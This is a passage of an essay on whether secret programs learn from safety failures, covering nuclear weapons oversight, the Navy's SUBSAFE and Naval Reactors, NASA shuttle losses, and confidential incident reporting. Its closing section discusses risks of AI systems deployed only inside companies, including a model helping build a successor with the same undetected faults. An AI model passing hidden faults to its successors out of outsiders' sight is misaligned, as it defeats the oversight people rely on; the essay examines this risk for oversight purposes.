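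The board also had to abandon a review of the electrical testers at Pantex. A faulty tester could send stray current into a nuclear explosive, a danger closely related to the one Spray studied in burnt circuit boards. The department had paused its help in March while it considered whether the board had the power to review the subject.

Some of the missing paperwork concerned old disputes. In 2019 the board recommended safety improvements at the South Carolina plant that handles tritium, a radioactive gas used in warheads. The department rejected the recommendation, so the board asked for annual progress reports instead. The board did not receive the report due in April 2026 or that year's report on preventing accidental chain reactions.

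Nobody has publicly linked an accident to these refusals, but the department is raising production at the same time. Neugeboren (2026) reported in late November, in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, that the dispute over the Nevada site continued.

In August 2026, the department also revised 46 of its operating directives and cancelled four under an initiative called Project Velocity. It says it wants to judge contractors by results instead of by whether they followed procedures. In November, a group of senators asked its inspector general to investigate, partly because they feared the changes had ended standard reporting of accidents and injuries. If they are right, cleared critics will have less information to review, even where the department gives them access.

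### Reactor rules that only companies could read

The Energy Department also rewrote safety rules for experimental civilian reactors out of public view. *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (Brumfiel, 28 January 2026) reported that the department had shared the new rules with the companies it was regulating but not with the public. The department was trying to have at least three reactors running by 4 July. It released the rules about a month after that report, and they sharply cut environmental and security requirements, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026).

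The only outsiders who had read the rules were companies that stood to benefit from lighter ones. They had the technical knowledge to find a mistake, but little reason to complain about one that made approval easier. Publication let independent engineers examine the cuts, but did not reverse them.

Safety findings from those reactors may also matter for commercial plants. A rule the NRC completed in October 2026 lets companies reuse test data from Energy Department and Pentagon reactors when they apply for commercial licences. Opponents worried that some of the data could be classified, which would keep outside experts from checking it, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The commission replied that it would still do independent reviews.

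### The case for and against cleared critics

The strongest reason to rely on cleared critics is their access to real hardware. Spray's group could burn weapon parts, while a journalist or an unaffiliated physicist could only have guessed how fire would affect those parts. Cleared critics can also describe a weakness exactly without telling thieves or enemies how to exploit it. Thousands of people heard the burnt-board briefing over 15 years, but the public debate did not begin until the spring of 1990.

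But the same few people tend to do the checking, and most of them made their careers in the program. Foster, who served on the Drell panel, was a former director of the Livermore laboratory. He later chaired another panel for Congress whose members included Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos. Both were still willing to criticize the government. Agnew, Foster and colleagues (2002) wrote that their two earlier reports had described a "disturbing gap" between the government's policy of keeping the stockpile safe and reliable and what it actually did. But because such people all learned the subject in the same few laboratories, they may miss some problems, and it is harder to know which ones.

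A government can also ignore cleared critics without anyone outside finding out. The public did not know about Fowler's letter in 1974, so no voter or reporter could ask why the missile was still on alert in 1980. The history of safety work was also hard to get. In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, Stevens (2001) set out to describe decades of this work without classified information, but the government restricted the document to official use. The National Security Archive obtained it about 20 years later through a freedom of information request. One passage says the public should understand that the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

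Critics may also keep quiet because they could lose their clearance, and with it their career. The AEC revoked Robert Oppenheimer's clearance in 1954, partly because he had opposed building the hydrogen bomb. The Energy Secretary cancelled that decision in December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, and criticised the AEC for denying him a fair hearing, according to Artvoice's *Federal Judge Denies DOE Motion to Dismiss Frank Rose Lawsuit* (2026).

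Oppenheimer's dispute was about which weapons to build, not mainly about accidents. Harold Hering, an Air Force major, raised a question closer to safety in 1973 while training to launch Minuteman missiles. He asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force said he did not need to know, took him off missile duty and later discharged him.

Peurifoy argued with the Air Force for much longer than Hering did, but he stayed at Sandia for 39 years and retired as a vice president, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico. He wanted to make the weapons safer and did not dispute that the country should have them, which may be why his employer tolerated him. Agnew also asked for a better weapon. Three or four careers are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that the people who run a program listen to criticism of its equipment more readily than to doubts about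 its purpose or its leaders.

Regulators who work in public can lose their jobs too. President Trump dismissed the NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025, after Hanson spoke publicly about the agency's independence. ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* reports that no president had fired a commissioner before. Reporters could at least cover Hanson's dismissal, but an engineer who loses a clearance may not be free to explain the dispute that led to it.

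The safety board has one protection that Peurifoy lacked. Congress requires it to report twice a year on every written request for information that the Energy Secretary has refused. Outsiders learned from these reports about the missing Nevada schedules and the abandoned review at Pantex, without seeing any secret information.

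## How did the US Navy improve submarine safety in secret?

Peurifoy warned about unsafe missiles for sixteen years but had no power to keep one off a bomber. Under a US Navy program called SUBSAFE, by contrast, a submarine leaving a shipyard may not dive freely until the engineers who check its safety agree that it is fit. American submarines are among the country's most secret machines, and the Navy says it has never lost one that SUBSAFE had certified. SUBSAFE is probably the best example of a secret program learning from an accident.

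### The loss of *Thresher*

The nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern United States. All 129 people aboard died, 17 of them civilians. She was the first of a new class and had just left a shipyard.

The Navy thinks the trouble on *Thresher* started in her pipes. About 3,000 of her pipe joints were held together by a melted silver alloy and exposed to full sea pressure. In 2003, Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan, then in charge of SUBSAFE's technical requirements, told Congress that the shipyard had tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 of these joints, on condition that the work did not delay the ship (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003). About 20 of them, or 14%, were below standard. At that rate, more than 400 of the 3,000 would have been below standard. If the inspectors picked the joints at random,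 the true number was probably between 250 and 600.

At least one joint probably gave way and flooded the engine room, and the crew could not reach the equipment needed to stop the water. Salt spray short-circuited electrical gear, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. As a last resort, the crew tried to blow the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air apparently froze and blocked the pipes. The Navy has never established the exact cause, and some specialists think an electrical failure stopped the reactor before any serious flooding.

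The Navy had put the schedule ahead of the test, and nothing in Sullivan's account suggests that secrecy hid the bad joints from people who could have acted.

After the accident, the Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive. A court of inquiry made 19 recommendations, and within two months the Navy created SUBSAFE. It issued the certification rules that December. Each submarine was restricted in depth and manoeuvres until it was certified, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), an inquiry into the loss of a space shuttle. These restrictions gave the fleet a strong reason to want the repairs done.

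### What SUBSAFE requires

SUBSAFE aims only to keep water out of a submarine and to get the submarine back to the surface if water gets in. Other programs deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. The Navy defines a boundary around the structures and equipment that matter for these two aims, and applies the SUBSAFE rules to everything inside it.

For work inside the boundary, the Navy requires written proof that workers used the right material and installed it correctly, and that it passed its tests. Without that proof, the Navy does not accept even a perfect weld. The people responsible sign the records, and the Navy keeps them for the life of the submarine. If somebody later opens a certified system to repair it, the people who authorise, do and check the repair must sign for it too.

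Three separate offices share control. Technical specialists set the requirements and decide on exceptions, while program managers are responsible for cost and schedule. A safety and quality office runs SUBSAFE and audits everyone else. Before a submarine goes to sea, its program manager presents the evidence with the other two offices present, and any of the three can stop the process until the others have addressed its objection.

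The auditors check a sample of each submarine's records and equipment. They also inspect the shipyards, contractors and Navy offices that do the work. Every year, staff watch a video about *Thresher* and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Many designers and senior managers go aboard for sea trials, so they share some of the risk.

By the mid-1980s these habits were weakening. The Navy ordered a review in 1984 and set up the independent safety office in September 1985. Its auditors found faults, and some parts covered by SUBSAFE had failed in service. A panel of senior specialists then found that past success had made people complacent and that they were starting to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 added urgency to the review. The Navy noticed this decline without losing another submarine,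 which is better evidence that it had learned than an unblemished safety record would be.

### How much the losses prove

Sullivan counted 16 submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. At that rate, the Navy would have lost about 21 more by now, but it has lost one, USS *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard.

*Scorpion* did not have SUBSAFE certification. Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that the program would not have prevented, but nobody has established what happened. Leaving her out of SUBSAFE's record is fair when judging whether certification works, but less so when judging how quickly the Navy learned, because it was still sending an uncertified submarine to sea five years after *Thresher*.

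The comparison with 1915 also overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because early submarines were much more primitive. Only three of the 16 losses came after the Second World War. *Cochino* sank in 1949 after battery explosions and *Stickleback* in 1958 after a collision, so *Thresher* was the only one of the three lost in the way SUBSAFE was designed to prevent.

The drop in submarine losses after SUBSAFE is encouraging, but there are also statistical reasons why it doesn't prove that the program reduced the risk. The Navy started SUBSAFE because it lost *Thresher*, so the period before the program was bound to end with a loss. Excluding *Thresher*, the Navy lost two submarines in the 18 years before SUBSAFE and one in the 63 years since. If the risk had never changed, there would still be about a one-in-eight chance that at least two of those three losses would fall in the earlier period.

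Two collisions give more evidence about whether the submarines can recover from damage. In 2005 USS *San Francisco* hit an underwater mountain at full speed. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Relieves Commanding Officer of Damaged Seawolf-Class Sub* (2021) reports that 98 of the crew were injured and one later died. USS *Connecticut* hit another underwater mountain in October 2021. Both submarines reached the surface and got home, though *Connecticut*'s crew struggled to keep her afloat. Nobody knows whether submarines built to the older standards would have survived.

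SUBSAFE does not cover the mistakes that caused the *Connecticut* collision. According to The War Zone's *The Story Of How The Submarine USS Connecticut Crashed*, Navy investigators blamed weak command and lax performance of basic tasks. The captain's superiors had warned him in writing in July 2020 about poor supervision and in February 2021 about his reluctance to accept feedback, but they left him in command.

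### Rickover's reactors

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded Naval Reactors, the organisation responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion, in 1948 and ran it for almost 34 years. He kept as much authority as he could in his own office, whereas SUBSAFE divides authority among three offices.

When Rickover retired in 1982, President Reagan preserved the arrangement by executive order, and Congress later put it into law. The director serves for eight years and holds senior posts in both the Navy and the Energy Department. Bowman, Rickover's third successor, described the job to Congress in 2003 in *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*. He was responsible for each reactor from its design to its disposal, including the training of its crew, and he personally interviewed every officer who wanted to join. His senior managers had spent an average of more than 25 years in the program. An engineer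 who designed a component could expect to be responsible for it years later, as it wore out at sea.

The captains of nuclear ships had to report to Bowman regularly about their reactors, as did about 50 managers and field representatives. His staff were supposed to take small problems seriously and to ask which other ships might have the same fault, what the worst outcome could be, and who disagreed with the proposed solution. Bowman wanted every engineer to be responsible for safety, but he also kept a small group of full-time specialists to check that the others were not getting used to dangers.

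This arrangement made it harder for a warning to get lost between the designers and the operators. Naval Reactors didn't have the Soviet division between ministries, which allowed the weapons ministry to keep its findings from the Ministry of Power after the Leningrad accident.

It also has the AEC's conflict of interest, since the director both develops the reactors and enforces their safety standards. A long-serving director can also make a mistake that nobody below him can correct. The safety record so far is good. The Columbia board credited the nuclear Navy with more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the accident rate is about one in every 1,800 reactor-years. The Navy had 103 reactors in 2003, so that record could not rule out an accident about every 18 years.

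### The comparison with NASA

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam insulation from the fuel tank had struck the wing during launch. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem.

The investigators compared NASA with SUBSAFE, Naval Reactors and the Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the Air Force. Their main findings about the Navy and NASA were:

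| | Navy programs | Space shuttle program |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions to safety rules | Rare under SUBSAFE, and managers need outside approval | Easier to obtain |
| Control of safety engineering | Separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule | The program controlled it |
| Past accidents | Regular training built around them | A voluntary database and informal methods |
| Dissent | Naval Reactors' leaders ask for it | Struggled to reach senior managers |

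The board recommended that NASA give authority over technical requirements to engineers who were independent of the program's managers.

NASA was much more open than the Navy's submarine program, but this had not made its safety offices financially independent. In 1990 Congress's auditors reported that the offices got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. NASA did not centralise the funding, and the problem remained in 2003.

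The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's comparison of the Navy programs with NASA calls for some caution because the board chose those programs for their good records, a weakness that high-reliability theory shares. The board's executive secretary had worked at Naval Reactors' headquarters from 1969 to 2002, and its support team included several other veterans of the program. The technologies also differ, since the Navy can keep a doubtful submarine in shallow water while NASA had no way to send a shuttle only halfway to orbit.

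The Navy had also learned from NASA's openness. Between 1996 and 2003, Naval Reactors taught more than 5,000 of its people about the *Challenger* accident, which a public commission had investigated. NASA began studying the Navy's methods in August 2002. The two organisations finished an interim report that December, six weeks before *Columbia* was lost.

### Falsified steel tests

A system that relies on signed records can fail if somebody signs a false one. Elaine Thomas was director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, the Navy's leading supplier of high-strength steel castings for submarine hulls. According to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022), over 32 years she falsified test results for more than 240 batches of steel meant for 30 submarines. Those batches made up about half of the castings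 the foundry produced for the Navy.

The fraud must have begun around 1985, just as the Navy was tightening its audits. It ended in May 2017, when a laboratory employee noticed altered test cards. The foundry's owner, Bradken, told the Navy but then suggested that the discrepancies were not fraud. The company later admitted that this had hindered the Navy's investigation, according to the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020). A judge sentenced Thomas to 30 months in prison.

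A few independent tests would probably have exposed her. If half the castings were bad, five picked at random would all have been sound only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). The Navy would have needed spare metal from each batch, because a toughness test breaks the sample, but this would have cost little. By 2022, it had instead spent nearly $14 million and 50,000 hours of engineering work assessing the parts and the danger. There is no public evidence that the steel caused an accident.

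Other suppliers have had lapses since. In 2024 the Navy was checking at least 23 ships for faulty shipyard welds, although it said the welds did not affect safety (Ziezulewicz, 2024, *Navy identifies three vessels impacted by faulty shipyard weld work*). In August 2026 a wire manufacturer agreed to pay about $1 million to settle claims that it had skipped required tests on Navy products for ten years (Lotshaw, 2026, *Contractor Will Pay $1M To Settle Claims Over Testing Lapses*). It is unclear whether any of that wire went into submarines.

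The Navy has at least been willing to go without a submarine rather than let her dive uncertified. USS *Boise* missed her planned overhaul in 2013 because the shipyards had no room, last went to sea in January 2015 and later lost her certification to dive. The Cipher Brief's *The Navy is changing the way it does business* reports that the Navy decided in 2026 to retire her, after spending $800 million on the overhaul.

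Such delays put pressure on the people doing the checks. The Vanguard USA's *Navy Says Submarine Maintenance Delays Fell Over 40% in FY26* (2026) cites GAO's finding that government shipyards completed only 11% of major submarine maintenance on time between fiscal 2016 and 2025. The Navy says it has since cut the delays sharply. A wish to avoid delay limited the tests on *Thresher*'s joints.

### Pressure from outside

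The Navy reformed partly in public. The public learned of the loss of *Thresher* almost at once, whereas Soviet families waited decades to learn of some submarine accidents. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy questioned the Navy in June and July 1963 and again a year later. An admiral told Congress that the Navy had set up a system of audits, which it has kept ever since. SUBSAFE began in the same month as the first hearings, so it is hard to say how much Congress influenced the reforms beyond the effect of the shock of 129 deaths.

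The sailors' families had less power. A 1950 Supreme Court ruling generally stops relatives from suing the government over deaths in military service. The Navy also kept most of the inquiry's records from the public until 2020, when it began releasing them after a retired submarine captain sued.

Most of the evidence for SUBSAFE's success still comes from the Navy, which could hardly hide the loss of a submarine for long but can keep failed audits and near misses secret. The Navy commended a sailor aboard USS *South Dakota* who, in September 2026, saw the water getting shallower and raised the alarm before the rules required it. According to Blueconomy's *Il sottomarino nucleare USS South Dakota sfiora l’incaglio*, sources told USNI News that the stern touched the seabed anyway, but the Navy has not confirmed this.

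On 14 October the Navy removed the submarine's captain, second-in-command and senior enlisted sailor. Toropin's *Navy has quietly fired some commanders and other officials, drawing congressional pushback* reports that the Navy normally announces such dismissals, but this time it told neither the public nor the House Armed Services Committee. Two members of the committee wrote to the Navy on 12 November to ask what had happened and how badly the submarine was damaged. The Vanguard USA's *USS South Dakota Command Triad Relieved; Congress Not Told* (2026) reports that they acknowledged no law required the Navy to tell the committee about accidents at sea, although it had long done so.

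## Which conditions separated programs that learned from those that did not?

The US Navy and the Soviet weapons ministry both kept their reactors secret for decades, with very different results, while NASA lost two space shuttles in public view. Something besides secrecy must explain much of the difference. The table compares 19 programs, five of them open, on seven conditions that might matter.

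In the last column, "yes" means the people in charge corrected a known danger before it caused another serious accident. "No" means they did not, though several programs corrected it later. "Part" means they corrected only some of it or took many years, but the disaster they feared did not happen. A question mark after an entry means it is doubtful, and a question mark alone means the evidence is too thin even for a guess.

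| Program | Failures obvious at once | Insiders bore the harm | Safe to report | Safety separate from production | Warnings reached others at risk | Technology changed slowly | Outsiders could compel | Learned in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBSAFE | yes | yes | yes? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Naval Reactors | yes? | yes | yes? | no | yes | yes | yes? | yes |
| Soyuz spacecraft | yes | yes | ? | no? | yes? | yes | no? | yes |
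| US airlines since 1976 (open) | yes | part | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes? |
| Hanford's emissions | no | no | ? | no | no | yes | no | part |
| NORAD's warning computers | yes | no | ? | no? | ? | no? | yes | part |
| US nuclear bombs | part | part | yes? | no | yes | yes | yes | part |
| Los Alamos experiments, 1945–46 | yes | yes | yes? | no | yes | yes | no? | no |
| Soviet plutonium plants | part | yes | no? | no? | part? | yes | no? | no |
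| Soviet RBMK reactors | part | part | ? | no | no | yes | no? | no |
| Soviet rockets and missiles | yes | yes | no? | no? | ? | yes? | no? | no |
| Soviet submarines | yes | yes | ? | no? | part? | yes? | no? | no |
| Mark 14 torpedo | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | part | no |
| Patriot, 1991 | no | yes | yes? | no? | part | no | ? | no |
| NSA hacking tools | no | no | ? | no | part | no | part | no |
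| Commercial uranium plants (open) | yes | yes | ? | part | yes | yes | yes | no |
| US power reactors before 1979 (open) | yes | no | yes? | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Space shuttle (open) | part | yes | part? | no | part? | yes | yes | no |
| Boeing 737 MAX (open) | yes | no | ? | part | part | yes? | yes | no |

Anyone who fills in such a table already knows how each program turned out, which can bias them toward finding good conditions in the programs that went well. Three of the 14 closed programs and one of the five open ones learned in time. These proportions are nearly the same, but the known cases are not a fair sample.

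The clearest difference between the programs was whether warnings reached other people in the same danger. They did in all four programs that learned in time, but clearly did in only two of the 12 that did not. This is partly true by definition, because passing on a warning is a step in learning. But a warning can also reach people and change nothing. Louis Slotin had watched a colleague die at Los Alamos, and the staff of the commercial uranium plants could have read about earlier accidents, but nobody who understood the danger stepped in to stop the work. Sandia's engineers explained their burnt circuit boards to thousands of people but could not take missiles off bombers, whereas the people who heard the warnings in the nuclear Navy could keep a submarine in port.

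The power to stop work may matter more than a separate safety office. Independence probably still helps, since two of the four programs that learned in time had an independent safety authority, compared with one of the 12 that did not learn in time. Naval Reactors complicates this comparison because one director both develops the reactors and oversees their safety.

Slow-changing technology doesn't separate the programs that learned from those that did not, because ten of the 12 that failed to learn in time had it too. It may still make learning easier, but most of these programs didn't take advantage of it. Harm to insiders doesn't separate the two groups either, since Soviet rocket and submarine crews died from dangers that their superiors had seen before. In all four of the open programs that failed, an outside body had the power to compel changes, but a regulator can hardly order a company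 to stop a shortcut that the regulator doesn't know about.

Safe reporting may well matter as much as any other condition, but only two of its 19 entries are firm, probably because warnings that people were too frightened to give are rarely recorded.

All four programs that learned in time had visible failures, but so did seven of the 12 that did not, so visible failure seems useful but insufficient. An American Atlas rocket failed in December 1980 after an engine lost its lubrication. Eleazer's *Launch failures* says the Air Force already knew about the weak fittings and could have replaced them cheaply, but its managers were planning to retire the rocket and had little interest in old hardware. The same reasoning kept the Air Force from refitting its old bomber missiles.

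### Do organisations learn from failure?

Rocket launches suit a study of this question because most clearly succeed or fail. *Failing to Learn?* (2010), by the management researchers Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, compared organisations that put satellites and spacecraft into orbit. strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* reports that the study covered more than 4,600 launches by nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had suffered failures were less likely to fail again, while success brought little improvement.

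Madsen and Desai also estimated how quickly organisations forget these lessons. After a year, organisations retained 89% of what they had learned from a failure but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. If those rates stay constant, they lose half of what they learned from a failure in about six years (0.89⁶ ≈ 0.5) and half of what they learned from a success in about eight months. This would help explain why the Navy makes its submarine staff listen every year to a recording of a collapsing hull.

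The method behind these figures has a serious weakness, which *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* demonstrates with invented data. Suppose a rocket has a 1 in 100 chance of failing on each launch, and its builders never learn anything. The usual method predicts each launch from the running totals of past successes and past failures. After a failure, the total of failures stays the same until the next one, while the total of successes climbs. The next failure therefore always comes when the count of successes is at its highest, even though chance alone decided the results. The method makes it look as if success made people careless and failure made them careful. Running totals also distort the usual significance tests, which then show an effect far more often than they should.

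The same critique applied the method to American liver transplants, counting a patient's death within a day as a failure. The apparent learning from deaths in the real hospital records was only about half as large as in random data that contained no learning. A more reliable test, using more than 111,000 transplants, found that a death did not make the next patient at the same hospital safer. If anything, the next patient's risk was higher.

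*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* does not claim to refute Madsen and Desai, whose extra controls may have reduced the problem. The transplant test also covers at most the next ten operations, while a hospital may need months to change how it works. I would still give the 89% and 34% figures little weight. It is plausible that organisations learn more from failure than from success, but the evidence is weaker than those figures suggest.

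### Near misses and small numbers

University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) notes that launch failures are hard to conceal. This is one reason rocket programs may give too optimistic a picture of other programs.

A near miss is much easier to ignore than a disaster. In October 2002, foam fell from the shuttle *Atlantis*'s fuel tank and damaged a booster. The University of Colorado Denver reports that the flight counted as a success, so NASA barely followed up on the damage. Three months later, foam fatally damaged *Columbia*, and investigators recommended 29 changes.

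In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested how people react to near-misses by asking them to judge the manager of an imaginary space mission. When luck alone had saved the mission, participants rated the manager about as highly as one whose mission had succeeded without a near-miss. They rated the manager lower when the same decisions ended in failure.

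Airlines have the same difficulty with risks that have become routine. In March 2000 a Southwest Airlines jet landed too fast at Burbank, California, crashed through a metal fence and stopped near a petrol station. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) describes the steep, fast approach as a risky habit that had come to seem normal because nothing bad had followed. The example comes from Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, who asked in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (2016) whether airlines can keep improving now that accidents are so rare. They recommended that airlines collect data on more kinds of near miss.

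A program with only one or two accidents has to learn more from each. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways to do this: studying one event in much greater detail, from several points of view, or simulating events that never happened. Sandia's engineers used simulation when they burned weapon parts to see which switches would fail.

Neither method guarantees a correct answer. March and colleagues point out that an organisation needs its members to agree on what happened and to be right, but they can agree without being right. The investigators at Plesetsk agreed that a careless crew had destroyed the rocket, and launches resumed with the probable cause still in place. A near collision is also ambiguous, because it shows both that aircraft can come dangerously close and that the pilots avoided each other.

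People tend to resolve such ambiguities according to what they already believe. *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, a review of this research, concludes that effective learning from rare events is uncommon, and that people who think they have nothing to learn seldom learn anything. Soviet reactor designers had roughly that attitude before Chernobyl.

### Secrecy that nobody intends

NASA did not classify the fault that destroyed the shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the boosters' joints on earlier flights, and engineers had reported the damage. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters argued by telephone that the seals might fail in the cold. Their own managers overruled them, and the NASA officials who gave final approval never heard about the argument.

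In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan blames the failure to learn on structural secrecy, the barriers to information that exist inside an organisation even when nobody is hiding anything. Each level of management gives the next a shorter summary, until a worrying detail is one line in a list of acceptable risks. Extra paperwork can make this worse, because busy people stop reading it and trust the "acceptable" label.

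Vaughan found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. Those rules did not clearly require them to tell the most senior officials about a dispute that people at lower levels had settled. Each safe return with damaged seals had also made the damage look more normal, a process she called the normalisation of deviance.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident was less forgiving. It thought managers at NASA's Marshall center, which oversaw the boosters, tended to keep serious problems to themselves. A short summary sent upwards looks the same whether the manager wrote it to save his boss's time or to protect himself.

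Marais (2005), in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*, explains why organisations drift towards danger even when nobody wants an accident. Managers can measure output this month, but they can judge safety only indirectly and over years, so the benefit of a shortcut appears long before the harm. Marais found that accidents in different industries had two problems in common, which were that safety staff had little influence and departments communicated poorly.

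Publishing everything would not cure either problem. Bert Dunn's warning about stuck valves stalled inside an ordinary company.

### When confidentiality helps

The armed forces also keep some accident evidence secret because they think secrecy makes flying safer. After a serious crash, the US Air Force normally runs two inquiries. In one, a safety board tries to find the cause quickly and may promise witnesses confidentiality. The Air Force may use their statements to prevent accidents but not to discipline them or defend a lawsuit. Witnesses who lie lose this protection.

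A separate accident board then prepares a report for the public, the courts and the families. The safety board gives it the wreckage, flight data and maintenance records, but not the confidential statements. The accident board has to interview the witnesses again, without promising them confidentiality. In 1984 the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold confidential statements from an ejection-seat manufacturer that wanted them for a lawsuit.

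Serious Air Force accidents fell from about 44 per 100,000 flying hours in 1947 to fewer than two in most years since 1990. Better engines, simulators and training explain much of the decline, and nobody can say how much the promises of confidentiality contributed.

Flight simulator experiments give more direct evidence. Researchers put novice pilots through simulated dangerous incidents and randomly assigned them to different conditions of accountability. Those who had to answer to a superior were less likely to think about what they could have done better, and so learned less. Reports by experienced airline and private pilots after real incidents showed a similar pattern. The effect on military pilots could be larger, since they have much more to lose than a novice in a simulator.

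A promise of confidentiality meant to encourage honesty can also hide negligence. In October 1948 an Air Force B-29 caught fire and crashed in Georgia, killing nine men. The widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, arguing that disclosure would harm flying safety as well as national security, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted the claim of secrecy without any judge reading the report. One engineer's daughter found a declassified copy in 2000. It contained little about secret equipment, but it showed that the Air Force had not fitted heat shields meant to prevent engine fires.

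Separate inquiries reduce this danger because the families get a report of their own. Some danger remains because witnesses may be less frank the second time and the families cannot compare the two accounts.

Civil aviation has a different arrangement, which grew out of a failure to share a warning. On 1 December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood when they could descend and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but not TWA's.

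The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over the reports, while the FAA paid for the work. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin attendant describes an incident on a form, with contact details on a separate strip.
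2. Experienced analysts read the report and may telephone the reporter with questions.
3. They return the strip, which proves that the person reported, and remove names and other identifying details from the record.
4. They warn the FAA or others about urgent hazards, and add many reports to a public database.

The FAA promises not to use these reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation some other way, it will normally waive the penalty if the person reported it within ten days, the violation was accidental, and the FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years. These limits address much of the objection about negligence, because a reckless pilot gets no protection.

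NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. That is good evidence that people trust the system, but it doesn't prove that the system prevents crashes. Because reporting is voluntary, the totals can't be used to tell whether an error is becoming more common. People also tend to report what surprises them, so they are less likely to report a steep approach that everybody flies.

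The system publishes what happened without identifying the person involved. The Soviet inquiry at Plesetsk did the opposite, blaming the crew while keeping the explosion secret. INPO's and WANO's confidential reviews of nuclear power plants fall somewhere in between.

### What official reviews found

Several American reviews have examined whether secrecy harms the technical work it is supposed to protect. Defense Science Board (1970) contains the bluntest answer, from a task force of scientists and engineers led by the physicist Frederick Seitz. Its nine members included Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, and they consulted Admiral Rickover. The task force thought the Pentagon could cut the amount of classified technical information by "perhaps as much as 90 percent".

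That figure was their opinion, which they supported with examples rather than measurements. One example was the American lead in computers and microwave electronics, which they said grew after the government released its wartime research in 1946. Those fields might have grown quickly anyway. They also doubted that secrecy gained much time. They guessed that even tightly held information would stay secret for about five years, and thought nobody should count on more than one year for anything vital.

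The task force was mainly concerned with technical progress, but two of its points bear directly on safety. It warned that classification can stifle critical discussion and review, and that "special access" rules, which limit information to a list of approved people, would probably hold back difficult programs. It also accepted that the Pentagon should hide major weaknesses in its weapons until it had repaired them, provided that secrecy did not stop people from recognising or fixing them. The bomber missiles that Sandia worried about did not meet that condition four years later, or for many years afterwards.

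In 1997 a commission created by Congress and chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan reached a similar conclusion. It argued that officials who classified less would better understand why the remaining secrets mattered, and would protect them better. Issues in Science and Technology's *Summer 1997 Update* (1997) reports that officials were then making about 3 million new classification decisions a year, a record low.

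The commission was repeating an old complaint. Its appendix, *Major Reviews of the U.S. Secrecy System*, shows that a Pentagon committee found in 1956 that overclassification had reached "serious proportions". A congressional subcommittee explained in 1958 that this happened because the Pentagon punished officials who classified too little but not those who classified too much.

An official deciding whether to tell another plant about an accident faces much the same choice. He may lose his job if he shares the report and it leaks, but if he withholds it and somebody at the other plant dies, nobody may ever connect the death to his decision.

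## Do these lessons apply to AI developed and used inside a few companies?

An employee of an AI company who learns of an accident with an unreleased system faces a similar choice, although the secret belongs to a company instead of a state. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warned that using very advanced systems inside a company (internal deployment) could be riskier than releasing earlier systems was.

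Internal deployment matters more if AI can speed up AI research. A company whose model programs well can sell access to it, or keep it private and use it to build the next model. Selling access brings in money but also helps competitors. Stix and colleagues therefore expect companies to keep more of their best systems internal and never release some of them. An unreleased model could help design its successor and then be retired before any outsider could find its faults. The successor might have the same faults, because the older model may have written some of its code or training material.

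AI already does much of the programming at these companies. Google was using it to generate more than a quarter of its new code in 2024. Anthropic reported in *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted that May. Writing code is only part of research, so these figures don't show that AI is running the laboratories. The prediction that companies will hold systems back is less certain, since they need customers to fund their work and were still releasing new models in 2026.

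### Comparisons with other industries

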